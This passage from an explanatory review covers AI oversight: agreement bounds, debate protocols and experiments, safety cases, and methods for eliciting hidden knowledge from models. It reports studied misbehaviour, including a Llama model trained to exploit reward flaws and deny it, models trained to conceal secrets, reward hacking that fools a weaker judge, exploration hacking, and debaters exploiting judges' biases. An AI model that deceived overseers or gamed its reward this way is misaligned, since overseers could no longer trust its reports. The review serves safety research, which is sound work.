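messages. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior. Each agent's evidence sorts the *D* states into groups that the agent can't tell apart, and a message that teaches the agent something splits at least one group. An agent can split groups at most *D* − 1 times, so *N* agents can do so fewer than *ND* times. According to the proof, agents who still disagree never exchange more than about *N* messages before the next split, which gives *N*²*D* messages for each objective. The agents then adopt a common prior and use Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term.

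The first stage seems to need an extra condition, that the two parties share a common prior. Suppose neither has any private evidence, and one party's prior gives the diamond a 0.7 chance of being safe while the other's gives it 0.3. The announcements rule out no states, so no group splits, and both parties keep their estimates however long they talk. To agree, one of them would have to give up their prior, and nothing they hear requires a Bayesian to do that.

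### Ten objectives and a million states

Suppose one person and one AI system want to agree on ten objectives, each depending on twenty yes-or-no facts. They want an error of at most 0.01 and a total failure probability of at most 0.1. Then *M* = 10, *N* = 2 and *D* = 2²⁰. The table ignores the constant factors, which the theorems don't specify, and sets the prior distance ν to 1 in the bounds that depend on it.

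| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, any method | 266 bits |
| Lower bound, gradual updating | 4.2 × 10⁷ bits |
| Upper bound, reaching a common prior | 4.2 × 10⁷ messages |
| Upper bound, agreeing after that | 1.3 × 10¹¹ messages |

The general lower bound and the upper bound differ by a factor of almost 500 million. Part of the gap comes from the units, since each message counted in the upper bound may be a real number. Nayebi shows, however, that two-bit messages give a bound of the same form.

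Much of the rest comes from the second term, which is far larger than it needs to be for two agents. It allows for agents who pass messages around a ring, and it contains δ² where Aaronson's theorem for *N* agents has only δ. Correcting the power of δ and recalculating reduces the term to about 3.2 × 10⁸. Aaronson's theorem for two parties gives a still lower bound. With a failure probability of 0.01 for each objective, the parties need at most a million messages per objective, or ten million in total.

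That still leaves a large gap between the bounds. The lower bound grows with log(1/ε), which is about 6.6 here, and the upper bound grows with 1/ε², which is 10,000. Aaronson found cases in which taking turns to announce estimates needs almost 1/ε² messages, but a different method needs only two messages in those cases. He left open whether there are cases in which every possible method needs a number of bits that grows as a power of 1/ε.

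With only twenty facts, the parties could share their evidence directly. Each party's evidence narrows the possible states to one of at most 2²⁰ groups, so identifying that group takes at most 20 bits. If the parties had a common prior, 400 bits would be enough for exact agreement on all ten objectives, even if each objective had its own twenty facts. Announcing estimates is useful when the parties know so much that sharing all their evidence would take longer.

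However, sharing evidence doesn't remove a difference in priors. If the parties had to describe their priors to each other, the number of bits would again be roughly proportional to *D*, because a description that gets every event right to within 0.01 takes at least 4.9 million bits. So without a common prior, agreement can take about as many bits as reporting a whole belief.

### Whether "all human values" are out of reach

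Nayebi concludes, both in the paper and in a June 2026 talk on it, that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should pick a small set of objectives instead. The theorems show that agreeing on a longer list of objectives can require the parties to exchange more bits, but whether agreement is intractable depends on how long the list is.

The general lower bound grows in proportion to *M*, the number of objectives. With two parties and an error of 0.01, a million objectives would take about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. The exchange becomes impossible only if *M* is astronomical. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state of the world, which for a hundred yes-or-no facts would mean about 10³⁰ objectives. The theorem doesn't show that people's values are that complicated, though they might be. If most of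 what people care about follows from a few thousand considerations, the relevant *M* is a few thousand.

The factor of *N*² also depends on the framework's requirement that every pair of agents agree, including every pair of people. With eight billion people and ten objectives, the formula gives about 4 × 10²¹ bits. But an AI system could serve people who disagree with one another. If it only had to agree with each person separately, the number of pairs would grow with *N* instead of *N*².

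All three lower bounds also concern worst cases. Some objectives and priors require this many bits, but typical ones may need fewer. The bound that contains *D* applies only to methods that update gradually, meaning that no message changes the relative likelihood of states by more than a fixed factor. This condition excludes plain, reliable statements of fact. If a model says "the power is off" only when the power is off, that message is impossible in half the states, so it changes their likelihood relative to the other states by more than any fixed factor. Nayebi argues, however, that realistic agents usually update gradually.

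Limited computing power makes agreement harder. Nayebi calculates that two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances would need more computational steps than there are atoms in the observable universe to imitate perfect Bayesians by random sampling. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better procedure might take far fewer steps. There is also a lower bound for sampling methods that grows exponentially with *D*, but it uses two priors whose distance shrinks exponentially with *D*. For a million states, such priors give almost exactly the same expected value to any objective between 0 and 1, so two parties with no other evidence would already agree to within 0.01. The example does show that random sampling can easily miss a rare state, which matters if that state is a disaster. For this reason Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the states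 that matter most for safety.

The framework can also handle narrower questions. An objective can be 1 when a particular action is best and 0 otherwise, so the parties only have to agree about what to do. This is the same saving as in the decision problems described earlier.

The most important assumption for eliciting latent knowledge is that the agents sincerely announce what they expect. Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting could only make the problem harder. The lower bounds may therefore understate the bits needed when an AI system might deceive people, and the upper bounds don't apply to such systems. An evaluation simulator would appear to agree with its evaluator almost immediately, because it announces the estimate it expects the evaluator to hold.

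## How few bits a judge must read in a debate

A judge who can't follow an AI model's reasoning may still be able to check a single step that a second model identifies as wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by having them debate. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

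"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments for either place. But if both models always choose their best reply, this one line of argument shows how all the others would turn out.

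The same idea works for calculations. To count the primes below 2³⁰ (about a billion), one debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the other debater says which. They then split that half in the same way. After 30 halvings, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE for a judge with limited time. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take astronomically long.

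"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time.

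### Checking one gate

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how few bits a judge can read and still get the right answer. The debate is about the value of a function *f* that maps *n* input bits to 0 or 1. Everyone knows *f*, and both debaters see the whole input. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits from the transcript or the input, choosing each one based on those already read. Each bit read is a query. The debate query complexity of *f* is the smallest number of queries with which an honest debater can always force the right verdict, whatever the opponent writes.

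The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes *f*, and each gate has at most two inputs. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob, who argues that it is 1, then points to one gate. The judge decides for Bob if Alice's value for that gate doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and Alice has given it the value 1. Otherwise the judge decides for Alice.

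A circuit of two gates shows why this works. Suppose a vault is exposed if its lock is open and its alarm is off, or if its window is open. Gate 1 combines the lock and the alarm with AND, and gate 2 combines the result with the window using OR. In fact the lock is open, the alarm is off and the window is shut, so the vault is exposed and the right answer is 1. Alice can write four things, and Bob can answer all of them:

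| Alice's gate 1 | Alice's gate 2 | Bob points to | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Gate 2 | Alice's own final value is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Gate 2 | Alice's own final value is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Gate 2 | 1 OR 0 is 1, but Alice wrote 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Gate 1 | 1 AND 1 is 1, but Alice wrote 0 |

If every gate's value follows from its inputs, all the values are correct, including the last. So when the right answer is 1, Alice must either admit it or write a value that doesn't follow from its gate's inputs. When the right answer is 0, she can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to.

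In a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. With a billion gates, Bob needs 30 bits to identify one, because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion, and the judge reads 33 bits out of the roughly one billion Alice has written.

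### Why the judge can't read much less

Suppose *f* depends on all *n* of its input bits, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping it changes the answer. The judge always starts with the same bit. The second bit can be either of two, depending on the value of the first. The third can be any of four, and so on. For a judge who makes *k* queries, at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 different bits can affect the verdict.

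If 2ᵏ − 1 is less than *n*, there is some input bit that the judge never reads in any debate. For some input, flipping that bit changes the right answer. But the flip doesn't change the verdict on any transcript, so whichever side could force a win before it can still do so afterwards, and the debate gets one of the two cases wrong. Therefore 2ᵏ − 1 must be at least *n*, which means the judge needs more than log₂ *n* queries.

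Sometimes this limit is exact. Suppose the question is whether any of 1,048,576 doors is open. The debater who says yes names a door using 20 bits. The judge reads those bits and one more to check whether the door is open, for a total of 21. By the argument above, 20 would not be enough. This debate is also short, because nobody has to write out a whole circuit.

A judge who chooses bits at random can't do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries, or 17 for the doors. For each input bit, they construct a transcript that fits two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. A judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell the two inputs apart.

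Their main theorem is that the problems needing only a number of queries proportional to log *n* are those in PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It may also use a hint of similarly limited length that is the same for all inputs of the same length. To prove that such problems need few queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a debate of the kind Irving and colleagues described, in which the judge may have to read a lot. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to a mistake in it.

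According to the paper, a million-bit input takes only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is roughly the minimum, and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it. For example, if the judge's calculation takes a circuit of *n*³ gates, cross-examination uses only 63 queries for the same input.

### One verdict at a time

A verdict is one bit, so learning the answers to *m* independent yes-or-no questions takes *m* verdicts. A full belief about twenty facts contains 1,048,575 probabilities, and six yes-or-no questions can locate each one to within 0.01, so recovering the whole belief would take about 6.3 million debates. At 33 bits per debate, the judge would read about 208 million bits. Reading the probabilities directly, to the same precision, would take only 6.3 million bits.

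Debate is more useful for checking a long report than for replacing it. A model could write out all 1,048,575 probabilities, and a single debate could test whether the whole list is right. The opponent would point to one wrong entry and then to one wrong step in the calculation behind it. The overseer would read a few dozen bits to check the list, and after that only the entries they needed. This is an inference from the cross-examination theorem, and it requires a calculation that everyone accepts as the correct way to get the list.

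Debate reduces only how much the judge must read. Someone still has to write the list and every step behind it, and the theorem does not limit how much work the debaters do.

### Facts the judge can't inspect

These results assume that the judge can read any bit of the input. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The proof of the lower bound shows why. If the judge can't read a bit, flipping it never changes the verdict on any transcript, so the same side can force a win either way, even though both debaters know the bit. A scoring rule faces the same obstacle when two states of the vault produce the same picture.

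Debate works better when the overseer has the data but can't interpret it, like the drone operator who sees every laser point but can't read shapes from them. In the SmartVault, the owner can inspect every action in a plan. If those actions, the starting state and the laws of physics together determine that the diamond will be gone, one debater could write out a simulation and the other could point to a false step. But the judge would need to know the starting state, and wouldn't know about a robber the sensors never recorded.

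Irving and colleagues also note that a dishonest debater could choose the random events in a simulation so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Their simulation protocol works only for deterministic simulations.

A debate can also reduce how many inspections an overseer has to make. In another example, two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal a single pixel. A debater can state a pixel's colour without revealing it, because an opponent who knew the claim was false could reveal the pixel and win. The overseer of a vault might similarly need only one measurement after a long argument, provided that some possible measurement would settle it.

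The overseer might instead give the judge access to the model's weights and internal activity, and have the debaters argue about what the model believes. The judge could then read any bit of the input. But cross-examination also needs a function *f* that identifies which patterns of activity amount to a belief that the diamond is gone, and nobody has one. Debate could verify a long calculation of *f*, but it doesn't supply *f* itself.

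The PSPACE/poly theorem also requires the judge's rule to be known, because Alice writes out the judge's calculation. She can't do this exactly for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden, such as large language models, among their open problems.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one might lose because defending the truth takes more computation than it can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that avoid this. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person makes only a fixed number of judgements, however large *T* is. This is consistent with the lower bound because each judgement may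 involve reading many bits. One version allows for human judgements that vary at random.

If a model drafts a contract, the protocol would let a person judge it by reading a few sentences, however long the contract is. But the model must be able to write out its full reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time. The steps can consult outside sources, such as a camera. If the camera gives a false picture, it would mislead both debaters and the judge, because the protocol checks only that the answer follows from what the sources report.

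Writing out every step could take extremely long, so a recursive debate lets one debater split a claim into a few parts, then split whichever part the opponent disputes. This saves writing but allows obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of her claims must be false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which would take too long, so Bob can't point to the mistake and loses.

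In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats.
4. In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to check directly.

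Alice is rewarded if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted. Suppose there are ten ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither debater can guess which. Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 0.9. Whichever one she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. In the next round, it is typically off by about 0.01. Alice can't earn much, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

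Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low and needs only a limited multiple of her computation. They also prove that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed reward, but only if she can answer every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

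For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, and this gives ρ = 4. The protocol rejects correct arguments that aren't stable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

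The guarantee is also weak for long arguments. Suppose Alice defends a calculation of a million steps by halving it 20 times. Both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and her guaranteed reward is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth of the reward at stake in the last round. The theorem separates honesty from dishonesty only if Bob's errors are smaller than that. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which contributes a factor of more than four trillion. Writing out a million steps would take far less work. As the paper acknowledges, the protocol saves work only when an argument is much more stable than this.

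All these protocols need two well-matched debaters, at least one of whom has learned to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider what a judge can do with just one model. If the result of a calculation stays the same when up to 1 per cent of the human judgements in it are wrong, the judge needs to check only on the order of 100 of them. But if a single wrong judgement could change the result, the judge may have to check them all. The main advantage of a second debater is that it can point to the wrong judgement, so the judge doesn't have to check every one.

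### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers an AI system that does research for its developer in an offline data centre. The team would train the system through debate and keep training it during use. The safety case has to show that training has taught the system to debate nearly as well as possible, that a system which debates this well rarely gives wrong answers, that its error rate stays low during use, and that so few errors can't cause a disaster.

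The team concludes that nobody can yet make this argument convincingly. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes. Random errors should average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. A debater could also define the same word differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last one wouldn't notice.

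The gap most relevant to latent knowledge is that a model may know something it can't argue for. It might have learned from millions of examples to recognise the signs of a theft, without having a chain of reasoning from the footage to that conclusion. UK AISI warns that this kind of knowledge may be hard to turn into deductive arguments. If so, a model could lose a debate despite being right, or training might teach it to give only answers it can defend.

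The last part of the argument works only when the stakes are low, meaning it would take many bad actions to do serious harm. The team notes that this probably won't be true of the most dangerous systems.

### Experiments with people and language models

None of the recent experiments measures debate query complexity, because their judges read the whole transcript and decide whom to believe. The experiments do test whether judges can use a mistake once someone has pointed it out, an ability the theorems assume.

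Early experiments gave the debaters a story and asked the judge questions about it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two with conflicting results. Debate didn't help judges who could read the story briefly, but it did help in the other experiment, where judges couldn't read the story but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of that benefit may come from debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from helping the judge reason.

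Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added almost nothing. That resembles cross-examination, where Bob makes only one move, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

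Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance.

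Style can also sway a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the right person. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

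Training on debates strongly rewards a model for finding such weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. In early runs, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

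## What experiments recover from models

Most experiments on real models have tried to recover something much smaller than a whole belief, such as a single probability, word or yes-or-no answer. Even these have been hard to recover reliably.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

One stated probability should be enough to convey all the information a language model has about a yes-or-no question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this on 200 cases from each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate one, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

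If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision whether to diagnose the illness adds none. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the model diagnosed the illness in 20 patients, of whom 12 were ill, compared with 18 of the other 80. The risk was then 60 per cent among the patients it diagnosed and 22.5 per cent among the rest, so its decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't.

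All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15.2 per cent for Llama-4 Scout and 4.9 to 6.2 per cent for the other models. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Some of the reduction may come from noise. If a model processes the same case slightly differently in each conversation, two answers contain more information than one, even if the stated probability leaves nothing out.

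The stated probabilities were still informative. In all but one combination, the decisions were consistent with a model that becomes more willing to diagnose as its stated probability rises.

The researchers also tried telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed more. The experiment doesn't show whether the models were already giving their best estimates or the announcement failed to work as an incentive.

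Another test matters more for recovering a whole belief. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of another fact, such as age group, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually violated this rule by more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. An overseer who tried to build a joint distribution from many short answers would therefore get inconsistent answers.

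Passing all these tests would show only that the model behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who holds the stated belief. A model that misreported its beliefs and adjusted its decisions to match those reports could also pass.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

An overseer can also learn what an agent knows by offering it choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at long tasks, its choices can reveal the transition probabilities of its whole environment, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The result applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities.

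Suppose a robot is trying to shut the vault door, and each push works with probability 0.7. The overseer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- flash a light, then push the open door on ten occasions, with at most *k* successes;
- ring a bell, then push the open door on ten occasions, with more than *k* successes.

The light and the bell only show which option the robot has chosen. When *k* is 6, the first option succeeds with probability 0.35 and the second with probability 0.65, so a good agent rings the bell. When *k* is 7, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it flashes the light. Because it switches at 7 out of 10, the estimate is 0.7. The overseer needs to see only the robot's first action, so each answer is one bit.

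The estimate is less precise if the agent is imperfect. Let *p* be the true probability, *n* the largest number of consecutive steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 100 attempts has 201 steps, because the agent has to return to the right state before each attempt. If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.053. Making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many attempts. With the same goal and δ, the estimate of a probability of 0.001 could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without having learned the chance of a rare disaster.

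To recover the whole environment, the overseer repeats the procedure for every combination of starting state, action and resulting state. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations. With 100 attempts per goal, a binary search finds each switching point in about seven choices, or about 14,000 choices in all. The total grows with the square of the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states, and therefore about 1.1 trillion transition probabilities for each action. A full belief about the current state requires only about a million numbers, although structure could reduce both counts.

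Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on a random environment of the smaller size. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones:

| Steps of experience | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
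| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped at first, then made little difference. The agents planned with models they had built from limited experience, so the remaining error probably came mostly from the agents themselves. All of them failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked fairly well on average.

This is the only experiment here that recovers a whole model of the world, and it depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at immediate goals, observing its choices doesn't narrow the possible range of any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that action's probability of success could be 0.01 or 0.99.

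Simpler questions can also be enough. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) offers the agent a choice between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. If the robot prefers a bet on three successful pushes in a row to a bet on one failure, but prefers the bet on one failure to a bet on four successes in a row, then *p* must be between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes also extends the original method to agents that choose at random and to those that can't see the full state of the world.

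The extension to hidden states requires goals that refer to the true state, even if the agent can't tell whether it has achieved them. In the SmartVault, the goal would have to be something like "the diamond is in the vault". If the goals refer only to observations, such as "the camera shows the diamond", an agent can be optimal without knowing what is really there. Cifuentes leaves open what the agent's choices would reveal in that case.

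Real agents are also better at some tasks than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent with a fixed imperfect policy for each goal will fall far short of the best possible performance on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time. For goals of depth 100, their method guarantees an error of at most about 0.007 on the transitions that pass, compared with 0.053 under the earlier bound. But the overseer needs a transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether it passes, so the method can only check knowledge the overseer already has. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent does badly at a goal, the same behaviour can look competent under a wrong model of the world.

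### Models trained to keep a secret

An agent that pursues its goals openly reveals what it knows through its choices. A model trained to conceal something is a harder test. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- **A secret word.** Versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never said it.
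- **The user's gender.** Other versions of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a man or to a woman.
- **A hidden instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt.

The researchers first checked that the models had the secret information. On tasks that required it, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had been given the secret openly. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. In the baseline test, the auditor saw only a prompt and the model's response.

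When the auditor asked directly, the best methods revealed the user's gender and the hidden instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. These methods used only text and had the model continue a passage the researchers had begun, instead of answering a question. They were much less effective at revealing the secret word. Methods that read the model's internal activity usually beat the baseline for the gender and the instruction, but by a smaller margin than the text methods did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a question without first retrieving the secret, so its activity at that moment would not contain it.

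In an earlier draft, methods that read internal activity looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on too narrow a set of conversations, which left obvious traces of the secret in the models' activity. They fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations. Secrets that a model picks up over long and varied training may be even harder to find.

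Each of these models held one planted secret. Guessing the user's gender recovers at most one bit, and a random guess is right half the time.

*Split Personality Training* deals with a larger secret. The model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to exploit a set of invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. The researchers gave it a second persona, which reviews each response and marks it as a pass or a fail. They tested it on responses of which half exploited one of the flaws:

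| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the second persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same text | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no knowledge of the invented flaws, so it must have detected 46.1 per cent of the exploiting responses from clues in the text. The second persona probably used some of those clues too. To estimate how much it relied on them, the researchers swapped the instructions attached to the responses in another experiment, with Gemma 3 12B. This reduced the accuracy of a persona trained on Gemma's own responses by 9.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points for a persona trained on another model's responses, which it could not remember producing. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its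 own reasoning, but call the estimate approximate.

The pass or fail mark is one bit, but the written reviews contained more information. They often named the invented flaw, and sometimes described it correctly before passing the response. In an empty conversation, the persona could often list several of the flaws it had learned to exploit. The researchers give examples of these lists but don't report what fraction of the flaws the lists covered.

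Without specific training, the persona was very bad at detecting made-up statistics. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case the persona has no hidden knowledge to report.

### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, at each token and layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a single number, such as a score for whether a statement is true. The probe therefore measures one coordinate of the model's internal activity, and each additional property requires another probe.

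An early test, in 2023, used "quirky" language models that gave wrong answers in certain circumstances. *Split Personality Training* recounts that linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' internal activity even when their outputs were wrong. But the probes still recovered only one answer at a time, and someone had to train them on questions with known answers. Like a reporter, a probe could also learn to track the evaluator's judgment instead of the truth.

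Probes can also do worse than a trained persona. On Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified misbehaviour with 88.2 per cent accuracy for types it was trained on and 81.0 per cent for new types. The trained second persona scored 93.9 and 90.6 per cent.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model that has been trained further to take activation vectors and an open question in ordinary language, and to answer in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The training set of about a million examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage.

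They then tested the oracles on the same three kinds of secret, although the oracles had not been trained on activity from any model trained to hold a secret. An oracle can answer any question put into words, but it got the secret word right only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read internal activity. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

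An oracle can answer correctly without having found anything hidden, because it can reconstruct the nearby text from the activity and answer from that (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report a particular concept that is present in the activity (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

Researchers can also use an oracle to answer one narrow question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. Comparing the scores that the oracle gives the two answers reduces its output to one number, like a probe's.

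### Putting a whole vector into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains a newer method that tries to describe everything in an activation vector without being given a question about it. One network turns the vector into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, the proportion of the variation among vectors that the reconstructions capture.

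These descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't use when someone asks for it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B on attributes of a text or its writer. One task is to choose, from nine options, the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers gave the model either the text or descriptions of four to eight vectors recorded while it processed the text. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. However, naming one language out of nine takes only about 3.2 bits.

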